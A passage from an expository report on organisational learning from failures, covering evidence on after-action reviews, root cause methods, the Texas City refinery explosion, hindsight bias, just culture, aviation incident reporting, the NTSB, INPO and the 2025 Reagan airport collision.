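Some of the larger effects are not robust. When teams held reviews to improve the whole team, and performance was measured for the team as a whole, the effect was 1.20. But this group of ten samples included two of the three extreme results, and without those two the effect was 0.55. Studies that used people's ratings of performance found an average effect of 1.07, compared with 0.58 for those that used objective measures. Many studies also did not assign participants at random, so teams that held reviews might have done better even without them.

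A later analysis, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)* (Keiser and Arthur, 2021), combined 61 studies of 915 teams and 3,499 individuals and found a somewhat larger average effect of 0.79. The two analyses probably share many studies, so the later one is not fully independent confirmation. The Australian Catholic University (ACU) rates the quality of the later analysis as fairly low because it did not analyse how much results varied between studies and its checks for unpublished results gave mixed findings.

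The two analyses disagree about what makes a review effective. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found a large advantage for reviews with a facilitator, but only two of their samples lacked one. QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), a summary for child welfare agencies, reports that Keiser and Arthur found team reviews worked better when the team led itself, while individuals did better with an expert. Keiser and Arthur also found that recordings and other objective records helped, whereas Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found that video and similar aids made almost no difference. The amount of structure made no difference in Keiser and Arthur's analysis, and Tannenbaum and Cerasoli had too few unstructured reviews to judge its effect.

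In a small randomised trial, *Facilitator-guided vs self-guided debriefing in immersive virtual reality paediatric emergency training* (2026), medical teams improved their teamwork by similar amounts whether a facilitator guided their debriefing or they ran it themselves, though some of the improvement may have come from practice. The teams with a facilitator thought their debriefing had been more effective. An organisation short of trained facilitators could reasonably start by letting teams review themselves.

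Reviewing successes may also help. Ellis and Davidi (2005) studied two groups of soldiers doing successive navigation exercises. One group reviewed only its failures, while the other reviewed its successes too and improved more. At the start, the soldiers understood their failures in more detail than their successes, so they probably had more left to learn from what had gone well.

Reviewing successes also helps in high-risk work because some successes are near misses, like the 2002 Atlantis flight that lost foam. The Army schedules its reviews before anyone knows how an exercise will turn out, whereas the other three forms usually begin only after something has visibly gone wrong.

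### Lasting skills and rare accidents

Most of these studies measured performance soon after the review, usually on a similar task, and few looked at whether the benefit lasted. *After-Action Reviews and Long-Term Performance* (Muñoz, Cortéz and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which 84 Chilean students trained on a computer game about escaping from a burning building. Half held a ten-minute review after each practice session, and the rest read unrelated passages. When they played again about twelve weeks later, the reviews had made no significant difference to how much skill the students had lost or how quickly they recovered it.

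This is weak evidence that the benefits of reviews fade, because the students who held them had not improved faster during training either. They did rate their own understanding more highly after every session. As in the trial with medical teams, people's opinion of a review was a poor guide to its effect on performance. That is a problem for companies such as Google, which regularly surveys its teams about how well the post-mortem process works.

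Other evidence is more encouraging. Muñoz and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which anaesthetists who had reviewed a simulated emergency scored 3.5 percent higher six to nine months later, while a control group did not improve. *Enhancing your practice*, an article on debriefing in radiology, cites a study by Wolfe and colleagues in which more patients survived cardiac arrest in good neurological condition after a hospital introduced debriefings. This study measured outcomes for real patients, but it compared one period with another, so other improvements in care could explain the result. Hospital teams also treat cardiac arrests often enough to get repeated practice.

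Testing whether reviews prevent rare accidents would be much harder. The American airlines that Haunschild and Sullivan studied had about 4 accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures. A trial would need about 5.5 million departures with reviews and another 5.5 million without to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a one-quarter reduction in that rate at the usual 5 percent significance level. A trial that counted only fatal accidents would need even more departures, because fatal accidents are rarer.

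The trials also measure only what the participants themselves learn. A test of the Davis-Besse crew a week after their incident would probably have shown a large improvement, but their improvement would not have helped the operators at Three Mile Island.

### From report to completed action

Drupsteen-Sint (2014), in *Improving organisational safety through better learning from incidents and accidents*, divides learning from an incident into five phases: collecting information, investigating, planning changes, carrying them out, and evaluating whether they worked. The phases contain 13 steps, and even a minor problem at one step weakens every later step. If each step succeeded 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, about half of all lessons would get through all 13. At 90 percent, about a quarter would.

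A survey and three case studies showed that the process failed most often in planning and evaluation. Many organisations investigated their incidents but made little effective use of the findings, as Babcock & Wilcox did after Davis-Besse.

Drupsteen-Sint looked for the underlying reasons in seven group interviews at industrial and construction companies. People lacked time or the necessary knowledge, feared the consequences, held beliefs that got in the way, or saw no urgency. She argues that addressing these causes improves the whole process, while fixing a single step improves only that step. For example, a better reporting form would not help an engineer who has no time to make the changes.

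Google's methods address some of these problems. The company advises managers to reward engineers for completing actions as well as for writing reports, because engineers rewarded only for reports may leave the actions unfinished. Twice a year it holds "FixIt" weeks, with small prizes for the engineers who close the most actions. But these prizes could encourage engineers to do the easy actions first, which is one reason to give each action a priority. When incidents recur, Google recommends asking whether the actions took too long and whether they were the right ones.

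An organisation can complete a corrective action and still leave the danger in place. A tracking system could have marked installing the indicator light at Three Mile Island as complete, although the light later misled the crew. To find the flaw, someone would have had to ask what the operators would see if the valve stuck open again.

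## What counts as the cause of a failure

People can learn from a post-mortem only what its account of the cause includes. The indicator light at Three Mile Island was a sensible remedy if the problem was that operators had no signal about the relief valve, but it did not address the valve's tendency to stick or the crews' training to rely on the water level.

Investigators mean several things by "cause". A counterfactual cause is something without which the event would not have happened, or would have done less harm. Every accident has many of these, including the decision to build the plant. A contributing factor need not be a counterfactual cause. Suppose that tiredness doubles the chance of a mistake and never prevents one. About half of the mistakes that tired crews make would then have happened anyway, and nobody can tell which ones sleep would have prevented. Investigators usually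 define a root cause as an underlying cause whose removal would prevent similar events as well as an exact repeat.

An investigator can always ask "why?" once more, so a chain of causes has no definite end, although the word "root" suggests one. Investigators stop when they run out of time or evidence, or reach something the organisation is willing to change. *Get To The Root Of Accidents*, an article in Chemical Processing, adds that they sometimes identify a cause and leave it out of the report for political reasons. Carroll and Fahlbruch think it is a mistake to look for the cause at the start of the chain, because the whole chain is a symptom of flaws in the system. Carroll calls the appeal of a single cause "root cause seduction" and says it gives people an illusion of control.

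### Three methods applied to one case

In an invented case, a nurse sets a pump to give a patient 50 millilitres of a painkiller an hour instead of 5.0, and a colleague notices just in time. The nurse was doing two people's work because the ward had unfilled posts. Another nurse had signed for a second check without making it, which was normal on busy shifts. The pump accepted any rate. The hospital had chosen it over a more expensive model with dose limits, and the staff who bought it had never seen the three earlier reports of the same mistake.

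In the "five whys", a method from Toyota's factories, an investigator asks "why?" about each answer in turn. Suppose a patient gets too much of a drug. One investigator finds that the nurse set the wrong rate on the pump after overlooking the decimal point. The nurse was hurrying, with twice as many patients as usual to look after, because the ward had unfilled posts. This investigator recommends recruitment. A second investigator traces the pump's missing dose limits to its purchase, and the purchase to reports that never left the ward. This explanation is also true, but it leads the investigator to recommend different pumps and wider circulation of reports. An investigator who stopped at the overlooked decimal point would have recommended retraining the nurse.

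The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which the psychologists Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed for US naval aviation, makes it harder to stop so early because the investigator looks for problems at four levels. In this case, the slip and the skipped check are unsafe acts, and the workload is one of the preconditions. The manager's tolerance of skipped checks is unsafe supervision, and staffing and purchasing are organisational influences. Because every incident goes into the same categories, a hospital can count which problems keep appearing. But filing the purchase under "organisational influences" doesn't explain why the buyers thought the pump was safe.

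Leveson (2004) argues that an investigator's model of accidents can limit which conditions the investigator considers. Most models describe a chain of events, which works well for broken parts and fairly simple systems. In her alternative, the Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), an accident means that a system failed to enforce a safety constraint, in this case that no pump may deliver a dangerous dose. The investigator works out who or what should have enforced the constraint, what each of them could do, what they believed, and what information they received. The buyers believed the pumps were safe because the earlier reports had never reached them, so the flaw includes the missing feedback as well as the purchase.

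A STAMP analysis covers people who were nowhere near the patient, including the pump's manufacturer and its regulator. It also takes much longer and needs information that a ward may be unable to get. The investigator still has to decide where the system ends, and therefore where to stop, but that choice is easier to see.

### The Texas City explosion

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. Operators were restarting a 170-foot tower that separates lighter from heavier hydrocarbons. They pumped liquid in for more than three hours without letting any out, until the tower overflowed into a pipe at the top. The pressure opened relief valves, which sent the liquid to a drum with a tall, open stack. The drum was a 1950s design, and the refinery's owners had never connected it to a flare, which would have burned off the vapour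 safely. Liquid shot out of the stack and formed a flammable cloud, which an idling truck probably ignited. All those who died were in or near temporary office trailers, some as close as 121 feet to the drum.

Three inquiries followed. Within two months, BP's own team published an interim account, the *Fatal Accident Investigation Report* (2005). It listed four "critical factors", which the team defined counterfactually: the release, the failure to follow the start-up procedure, the position of the trailers, and the use of the open stack. The team concluded that the explosion would not have happened if the crew had followed the procedure, although the procedure was out of date.

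According to Oil & Gas Journal's *BP issues recommendations to prevent recurrence of fatal explosion*, the final report singled out the operators' delay in drawing liquid off the tower, concluding that there would have been no explosion if they had started as soon as they resumed filling it. When they did start, the hot liquid leaving the tower heated the liquid coming in, which made matters worse.

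BP's team did look further, comparing each critical factor with a standard list of possible causes, which included "poor judgment" and "inadequate training effort", and then asking a series of "why" questions about the results. According to EHS Today's *BP* (2005), this identified five underlying problems, among them a lack of trust, unclear responsibilities and poor awareness of hazards. The team had also noticed that earlier investigations of incidents on the same unit mostly recommended training and better procedures, and rarely examined how the refinery ran the unit.

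The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but cannot punish anyone, spent two years on its investigation and asked why the operators had not realised that the tower was filling up. Its report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), attributes this partly to the instruments. The level gauge covered only part of the bottom nine feet. At 1:04 the liquid was 158 feet deep, but the control room display showed 7.9 feet, and the reading had been falling. A separate high-level alarm had failed. The operators were also probably exhausted after working 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row.

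The Board then traced these conditions to management. BP had set targets to cut budgets by 25 percent in 1999 and another 25 percent in 2005, and the refinery's central training staff had shrunk from 28 people to eight. The same stack had had eight serious releases that were not investigated. The Board concluded that organisational and safety failings at every level of BP had caused the disaster.

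At the Board's urging, BP also set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state. Its members included Leveson and Wiegmann. Under its terms of reference, the panel was not to apportion blame or duplicate the search for root causes. It examined safety at all five of BP's American refineries and found serious weaknesses at each. The panel concluded that BP had mistaken a falling rate of personal injuries for evidence that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007). Injury rates mostly reflect slips, falls and vehicle accidents.

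| Inquiry | What it examined | Who had to change | Examples of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BP | The explosion and the refinery's management | Mainly the refinery | Supervisors present at start-ups, current procedures, trailers moved, the open stack replaced |
| Chemical Safety Board | The explosion, BP's management and the regulator | BP's board, the refinery, the safety regulator, industry bodies and the union | Industry guidelines on trailers, a national inspection programme for open stacks |
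| Baker panel | Safety management at five refineries | BP's board and managers | Clear responsibility for preventing major accidents, better measures of that risk, monitoring by the board |

The Board found that cost-cutting had damaged safety, while the panel did not find enough information to decide whether BP had ever deliberately withheld resources to save money. Both findings can be right, because a budget cut can make a refinery more dangerous without anyone intending it.

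BP's central claim was also correct but incomplete. The Board examined five years of earlier start-ups and found that most had involved high liquid levels in the tower. Because this departure from procedure usually ended safely, it cannot by itself explain the explosion. A retrained crew would also have faced the same misleading gauge.

But a similar objection applies to the Board's organisational causes. The budget cuts had gone on for years before the explosion, and BP's other refineries shared several of the weaknesses without suffering a disaster on this scale. An organisational cause is most convincing when it connects to a particular step in the accident. In 2002, for example, BP engineers proposed connecting the stack to a flare, and the company chose a cheaper option. BP's own team agreed that a flare would have made the accident less severe.

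A fuller account did not guarantee a lasting lesson either. In a digest published for the twentieth anniversary of the Texas City explosion, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2025) linked it to a later fatal fire at the BP-Husky refinery in Toledo, Ohio, one of the five refineries the panel had examined.

### Judging decisions after the outcome

Investigators know the outcome, which changes how they see the decisions that led to it. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave participants a short account of a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked them how likely each of four outcomes had been. Participants who did not know the result gave a British victory a 34 percent chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57 percent. Fischhoff told other groups that one of the other outcomes had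 occurred, and each group rated the outcome it was given as more likely than participants who were told nothing did. The effect persisted in a further experiment when he asked participants to answer as if they did not know the result.

Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an outcome as more foreseeable once it is known. Fischhoff's participants also changed their minds about which facts in the account mattered. An investigator with the same bias would collect the warnings that pointed towards the accident and overlook evidence that pointed elsewhere.

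Outcome bias is the different mistake of judging the quality of a decision by its result. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey tested it in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). In one of their cases, a doctor went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8 percent of patients. Participants rated the decision as better when the patient survived than when the patient died, although they were given the same information about the risks. The lucky manager in Dillon and Tinsley's space mission study benefited from the same bias.

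Anyone who knows about the Texas City explosion can see that pumping liquid into a closed tower for three hours was dangerous, but the operators had less information. BP's interim report notes that a faulty flow meter showed between 3,000 and 4,700 barrels a day leaving the tower while the outlet valve was shut. The display of liquid leaving the unit did not show how much was coming in. BP's investigators later confirmed the overfilling by comparing the two flows, but nobody had set up the control room to show that comparison.

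Dekker (2002) describes how to reconstruct why people's actions made sense to them at the time. This helps with hindsight bias, but an investigator can still tell a sympathetic story that is wrong. Comparing the accident with similar work that ended well is a useful check. If most crews did the same thing, the investigator has to explain why it usually worked, as the Board's data on earlier start-ups showed.

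### Root cause analysis in hospitals

Hospitals provide the best evidence on what these investigations lead to, because they have carried out so many. They adopted root cause analysis from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and health systems around the world now endorse it for serious incidents. *The problem with root cause analysis* points out that the term covers a range of tools for establishing how and why an incident happened. Two hospitals that both report using it may therefore have investigated in quite different ways.

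Researchers often judge the resulting recommendations with a scale from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Training and new policies, such as retraining the nurse in the invented case, count as weak because they depend on people remembering and complying. Equipment changes that make an error impossible, such as a pump that cannot be set to a dangerous rate, count as strong.

*Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?* (Hibbert and colleagues, 2018) applied this scale to 227 analyses of very serious incidents in public hospitals in Victoria, Australia. Of the 1,137 recommendations, 8 percent were strong, 44 percent medium and 48 percent weak. Almost three-quarters of the analyses contained no strong recommendation. *Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 302 analyses from eight years at an American teaching hospital.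 Training was the most common type of solution, at 20 percent. Several types of event happened again after the hospital had analysed them, some of them repeatedly.

The findings show that a search for root causes often ends with the remedies that a much shorter investigation would have suggested, but neither study shows that root cause analysis fails to make patients safer. The scale rates the kind of action a hospital proposed, and a good training course may do more than a badly designed machine. A large hospital will also see some events recur even if its changes have made them rarer, and Kellogg and colleagues had no comparison with a hospital that did no analyses.

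This may be partly because people choose the remedy first. Carroll and Fahlbruch describe a study of a hospital incident in which separate groups had settled on corrective actions before the official investigation began. Retraining is also cheap, and a ward can arrange it without asking anyone else, whereas replacing every pump requires money and the agreement of people who took no part in the investigation.

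The 2015 Serious Incident Framework of England's National Health Service (NHS) required hospitals to investigate every incident that met a definition of "serious", normally within 60 working days. Hospitals usually used root cause analysis. NHS England, which runs the service, concluded that this produced many rushed reports that led to too little improvement, and in 2022 it replaced the framework with the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework.

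Under the new framework, each organisation decides in advance which kinds of incident it can learn most from and investigates those in depth. It can respond to others with something shorter, such as an after-action review. A few kinds still require a full investigation, including deaths probably due to problems in care. Investigators examine how equipment, tasks, staffing and surroundings affected one another instead of looking for a root cause. Organisations must also involve patients and families.

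The change directly addresses the shortage of time, but it may not lead to stronger actions. A hospital that investigates fewer incidents may still find retraining the easiest thing to recommend. Counting reports will not show whether actions have become stronger, because hospitals now choose what to investigate, so the number and type of reports will change even if patients are no safer.

### Whether a simple cause is enough

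The argument for simple causes is that people can act on them. A finding such as "poor safety culture" may be true and still leave a manager with no idea what to do. Gregory Stockholm, who spent 30 years investigating incidents in the oil industry, treats finding the cause, learning from it and taking action as separate obstacles in *Insight from Hindsight* (2011), so even a perfect analysis overcomes only the first. Carroll and Fahlbruch question whether every event deserves the same depth of analysis, and point out that simple workplace accidents hurt far more people than rare disasters do.

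The Texas City explosion is a good example of how identifying a simple cause can be useful. Seven months after the explosion, and 17 months before its full report, the Chemical Safety Board urged the oil industry to move occupied trailers away from dangerous equipment. The American Petroleum Institute, which writes many of the industry's standards, agreed to draw up new guidelines. Nobody needed to understand BP's budgets or culture first, because the trailers' position was a cause of all 15 deaths and moving trailers protects people from an explosion whatever sets it off.

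The instruction to follow the start-up procedure was just as simple, but crews had to follow it every time. If they had a 99 percent chance of following the procedure correctly in each start-up, independently of the others, the chance of at least one departure in 100 start-ups would still be 63 percent. Following the procedure also would not protect people from an explosion with another cause.

A simple cause can be enough if removing it would prevent many different accidents and the remedy keeps working when people are tired or hurried. An organisation can act on such a cause within weeks while a slower investigation continues. It has more reason to pay for the slower investigation when the same simple cause keeps recurring, as it did in the tower's earlier start-ups, because the earlier remedies have failed.

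## Blame, reporting and independent investigation

An investigator can trace a wrong dose to a ward's staffing only if someone admits that the second check never took place. People often have reasons to keep quiet. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) cites research which found that pilots leave incidents unreported because reporting takes effort, they fear the consequences, and they doubt that anything will change.

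Some errors also seem too small to mention. *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (Edmondson, 2003) describes how staff prepared a patient for a colonoscopy before a specialist reviewed the case and cancelled the procedure as unnecessary. After that, the staff had no obvious reason to write anything down.

### What an error count measures

In the early 1990s the organisational researcher Amy Edmondson studied drug errors in eight hospital units. *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) reported higher detected error rates in units where staff rated their nurse manager and their unit more highly. She had expected better-led units with better working relationships to have fewer errors. She argued that the count depends on how willing people are to report errors as well as on how many they make. She thought willingness might be the larger influence where errors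 have serious consequences.

In a punitive unit, a nurse who had made a mistake said, "I was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad." Managers of the more open units discussed their own mistakes with staff, according to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001). These differences appeared between wards of the same hospital, so a hospital-wide reporting policy may have little effect on a ward whose manager frightens staff.

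A unit that reports more errors can be the safer one. CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior* (2003) presents a choice between two units, one reporting a drug error every 500 patient-days and the other reporting ten times as many. Suppose the first makes 50 errors in every 1,000 patient-days and reports 4 percent of them, while the second makes 25 and reports 80 percent. The first will report two errors and the second 20, although the second makes half as many mistakes.

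Edmondson's study can't show that the well-led units were safer, because it covered only eight units and nobody knew the true number of errors. It does show that an incident count is hard to interpret on its own. A rise after a new manager arrives may mean that staff have become more willing to report errors, and a manager whose bonus depends on a low count can get one by discouraging reports. The best check is a measure that doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report, such as pharmacy records or radar tracks.

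### Just culture

The usual compromise is a just culture, in which people can report honest mistakes without punishment but the organisation still punishes recklessness, which usually means knowingly taking a serious risk without a good reason. Promising never to punish anyone would remove much of the fear of reporting, but it would also protect a surgeon who operated drunk, which few organisations would accept.

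The psychologist James Reason popularised a series of questions for telling blameworthy acts from honest mistakes. Did the person intend harm? Were they drunk or on drugs? Did they knowingly break a rule that was clear and possible to follow? The best-known question, the substitution test, is whether someone with the same training might well have done the same thing in the same situation. If so, punishing the individual will not make the next person safer.

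In the invented case of the painkiller pump, the nurse who set 50 instead of 5.0 made a slip, which is excusable under most tests. The colleague who signed for a check without doing it broke a rule on purpose. But skipping the check was normal on busy shifts, so under the substitution test the colleague is excusable too, and attention turns to the manager who tolerated the habit. This is useful, but by the same test almost any dangerous practice becomes excusable once enough people have adopted it.

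Sidney Dekker argues that who draws the line between error and recklessness matters more than where it lies. In many organisations a manager draws it, so the manager who left the ward short of nurses may also decide whether a nurse was reckless. The manager also knows the outcome, and outcome bias would probably have made the pump error look more reckless if nobody had caught it in time. Having people who do the same job judge the decision, without knowing the outcome, would reduce both problems.

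Other critics think organisations have become too forgiving. The doctors Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost argued in 2009 that hospitals should penalise staff who keep ignoring proven safety rules, such as cleaning their hands, once the hospital has made the rules easy to follow. Their argument applies more strongly to the "blameless" post-mortems common in software, which avoid faulting any individual. An organisation can answer it by holding a separate disciplinary inquiry in the few cases that need one. Dekker's objection is harder to answer, because someone still has to decide which cases need an inquiry.

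### Prosecution and lawsuits

Prosecutors can charge a health worker even if the hospital has promised its staff fair treatment. In 2017 a nurse in Tennessee gave a patient a paralysing drug instead of a sedative, after overriding a safeguard on the medicine cabinet and missing several warnings. The patient died. The nurse admitted the error at once, but the hospital failed to report it to regulators. In 2022 a jury convicted the nurse of criminally negligent homicide. Nursing organisations warned that others would hide their mistakes, while prosecutors argued that missing so many warnings went well beyond an honest error.

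The best evidence on how prosecution affects reporting comes from air traffic control. Dutch prosecutors charged controllers over a near miss on a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport in 1998, and controllers' representatives later said that incident reports fell by about half in the following year. In 2001, Denmark passed a law protecting people who reported incidents. Its air traffic service received more than 900 reports in the first year, up from about 15 the year before. Neither case is an experiment, and the Danish service launched a new reporting system at the same time. But the number of incidents can't have risen 60-fold in a year, so the increase must have come mostly from people being willing to report more of them.

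The effect of civil lawsuits is less clear. Lawyers often advise clients to say little, but lawsuits also force organisations to hand over documents. Joanna Schwartz, a law professor, found that some American hospitals learn from lawsuits about errors that their own staff never reported. After the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about errors and offering compensation, the rate of lawsuits fell by more than half. Claims may have been falling elsewhere in the state too, so openness may not explain the drop, but it did not produce the increase in lawsuits that lawyers tend to fear.

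### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board (Werfelman, 2024). Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. The crew reported it through a new anonymous programme at their airline. United warned its own pilots and notified the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but there was no established way to warn everyone else, according to NASA ASRS's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996).

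The FAA responded by paying for a national reporting system, which started in April 1976. It asked NASA to run the system because it recognised that pilots would not trust the body that could take away their licences (AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* quotes its reasoning). Anyone can report, including mechanics and cabin crew. The reporter's name is on a detachable strip, which NASA stamps with the date and sends back as a receipt without keeping a copy. Analysts remove other identifying details before adding a report to the public database.

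The immunity is narrower than many people assume. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA may not use a report to punish anyone, but it can act on what it learns elsewhere. It may then still record a violation, though it will not fine the person or suspend their licence if all of these conditions hold:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the person is unfit for the job;
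- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years;
- the person can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have known about it.

A pilot who strays into restricted airspace by mistake therefore has a strong reason to file promptly. That reason doesn't apply after a crash, because NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the name attached. As a result, the system is much better at collecting near misses than at explaining accidents. The FAA states that NASA has never breached confidentiality.

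By its fiftieth anniversary, the system had received over 2.3 million reports and sent about 8,150 alerts to organisations that could act on them, or roughly one alert for every 280 reports (NASA ASRS's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026)). NASA does not verify the reports and cannot order changes. Report counts also do not show where the danger is greatest. In February 2026, airline and air-taxi pilots sent in 4,695 reports and mechanics only 260, but this is little evidence that flying needs more attention than maintenance.

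### The National Transportation Safety Board

Because the NTSB does not regulate airlines, it can criticise the FAA without having to defend rules of its own. It still depends on outside organisations, which it calls "parties", for technical experts. The FAA is a party by law, and the NTSB chooses the others. Parties check the factual reports for accuracy and can propose findings, but the NTSB's *The Party System* says they take no part in the analysis or in writing the final report.

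A party to an investigation may still try to protect itself. The NTSB reported that the FAA repeatedly failed to provide information or gave incomplete answers during the investigation of the 2025 collision near Washington. Investigators also had to separate FAA managers from their subordinates at a hearing because they were concerned that the managers' presence was influencing the answers.

An NTSB investigation does not determine blame or liability. To keep lawsuits out of the process, the law makes the Board's entire report, including its conclusion on the probable cause, inadmissible in lawsuits for damages. This removes one reason to fight over the Board's conclusions. Investigators' separate factual reports are admissible, because families seeking compensation need to know what happened, so a company still has a reason to be careful about which facts it volunteers.

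The Board's independence from the White House is now in doubt. Under a 1974 law, the president could remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In May 2025 the Trump administration removed the vice chair, Alvin Brown, without giving such a reason, according to Democracy Forward, which represents him. In June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to remove a member of another independent agency (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). A federal court applied that decision to the NTSB in October and dismissed Brown's case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Brown v. Trump*). In January 2026, while Brown's case was pending, the Board still put the FAA's failures first among the causes of the Washington collision. It is too early to know whether members will be as blunt now that they have less protection.

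### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. It belongs to the companies it inspects. About every two years, a team of INPO staff and experienced people from other plants visits each plant, watches people work and gives the plant a grade. The visitors understand the job, and those from other plants take ideas back to their own.

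INPO also collects accounts of incidents from every plant, selects the important ones and sends out recommendations. Teams later check whether each plant has acted on them. Babcock & Wilcox's customers had no such system after the Davis-Besse incident in 1977.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) can't fine a company or close a reactor, so it relies on embarrassment and financial pressure. Chief executives learn the grades of one another's plants at an annual meeting, and the industry's mutual insurer takes the grades into account when it sets premiums. Joseph Rees explains in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that competitors put up with this because, after Three Mile Island, they believed another serious accident at any plant could end the whole industry.

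Peer pressure has sometimes been too weak. Rees describes how INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner a scathing assessment, and senior executives left. The threat of action by the regulator seems to have made INPO's criticism effective.

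INPO keeps its evaluations confidential, which encourages plants to be open with evaluators but prevents the public from judging how good the evaluations are. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant discovered a hole in the reactor's lid that neither INPO nor the regulator had caught. Leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel, down to a thin inner lining.

### The collision near Reagan airport

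On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter collided with an airliner that was about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The helicopter was following Route 4, a charted path along the Potomac River that crossed the approach to runway 33. It was at about 278 feet, although the route's maximum height was 200 feet. A helicopter flying at that maximum over the eastern bank would still pass only about 75 feet below a landing aeroplane.

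There was no shortage of data about the danger. The NTSB gathered records of earlier encounters between aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport:

| Source | Period | Encounters | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85, among 16,116 reports | 18 |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | January 2011 to August 2023 | 26, among 520 reports | 2 |
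| Controllers' mandatory reports | March 2013 to March 2024 | 90, among 172,518 reports | 8 |
| Army near-miss reports | October 2019 to February 2025 | None | 0 |
| Radar: under 1 nautical mile apart and under 400 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 | About 4,700 |
| Radar: under 1,500 feet apart and under 200 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 85 | 26 |

The 15,214 encounters were not all near misses. Controllers may let aircraft pass close together if a pilot can see the other aircraft and agrees to avoid it. The radar data don't record when this was happening, but they show how heavily the airport relied on pilots seeing one another, often at night. The 85 closest encounters left very little room for a mistake.

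Most of the organisations involved had only part of this information. The Army did not take part in the industry's data-sharing programme or monitor its helicopters' flight data, so it did not know how often they flew too high. On the stretch of Route 4 where the collision happened, about half of the flights in the previous 13 months had exceeded the height limit at some point. The airline had its pilots' reports but not the radar data. Helicopter operators often did not know that they had set off collision warnings in airliners, and one operator changed its procedures when it found out.

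The FAA had access to nearly all of these sources and still missed the danger. It had not used radar to count close encounters. An automated system flagged 874 potentially risky encounters near the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, but the reviewers focused on whether anyone had broken a rule and classified none as a near midair collision. Data from airliners' collision-avoidance systems were also falsely reassuring. The systems issued instructions to climb or descend 13.9 times per 10,000 flights near this airport, compared with a national average of 21.7. But they do not issue these instructions to aircraft descending below 900 feet, where Route 4 met the approach to runway 33.

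Tower controllers had understood the problem much earlier. After a near miss in the same area in 2013, they formed a working group and proposed moving Route 4 away from the approach. Members later told investigators that they knew of no formal reply, and one remembered hearing that the route had to stay for reasons of security or continuity of government. In 2022 the group proposed marking three "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, including the place where the aircraft later collided. The FAA refused because its charting rules applied that term only to movements on the ground. The FAA also could not produce any record of the annual route reviews that its own rules required.

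Some of this looks clearer in hindsight than it was at the time. Investigators knew which runway and route to look at, while the FAA was watching hundreds of airports. About one in 1,900 mandatory reports concerned a close call with a helicopter. But the controllers identified the right place without hindsight, in proposals they made years before the collision.

Fear of punishment explains only part of the failure. Some FAA employees feared retaliation, and one safety specialist would not talk to investigators until her retirement was final. Yet the tower's controllers said they felt comfortable reporting concerns, and they did so. Army pilots also said they could speak up, but they submitted no hazard reports in the year before the accident. Many believed that staying below 200 feet kept them clear of landing aeroplanes, so a close pass may not have seemed worth reporting.

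The FAA removed that part of Route 4 from its charts on 14 March 2025, three days after the NTSB urgently recommended closing it whenever runway 33 was in use. The FAA's own controllers, who knew more about the route than anyone at the NTSB, had been asking for a change for over a decade. The FAA had no deadline for answering them, but it has to answer an NTSB recommendation within 90 days.

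## How judgement is learned beside an expert

The controllers at Reagan airport could write down what was wrong with Route 4, but they would have found it much harder to explain in writing how an experienced controller senses that two aircraft will soon be a problem. People usually learn such judgement by working beside someone who already has it.

### Knowledge that is hard to write down

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, introduced the idea of tacit knowledge. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall steers towards the fall, and the curve that keeps the bicycle upright follows a simple formula:

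1/r = g tan θ / v²

where r is the radius of the curve, θ is the angle of lean, v is the speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At a lean of 5 degrees and 3 metres a second, the right curve has a radius of about 10 metres. At twice that speed, it has a radius of about 42 metres. Cyclists steer roughly this way without knowing the formula, and memorising it teaches nobody to ride.

Other knowledge could be written down but hasn't been, sometimes because its holder wants to keep it secret or doesn't realise that it matters. The sociologist Collins (2001) defines tacit knowledge broadly enough to include both what people have not put into words and what they cannot. An organisation about to lose an expert needs to know which of the expert's knowledge is merely unwritten, because it can still record that knowledge by asking good questions.

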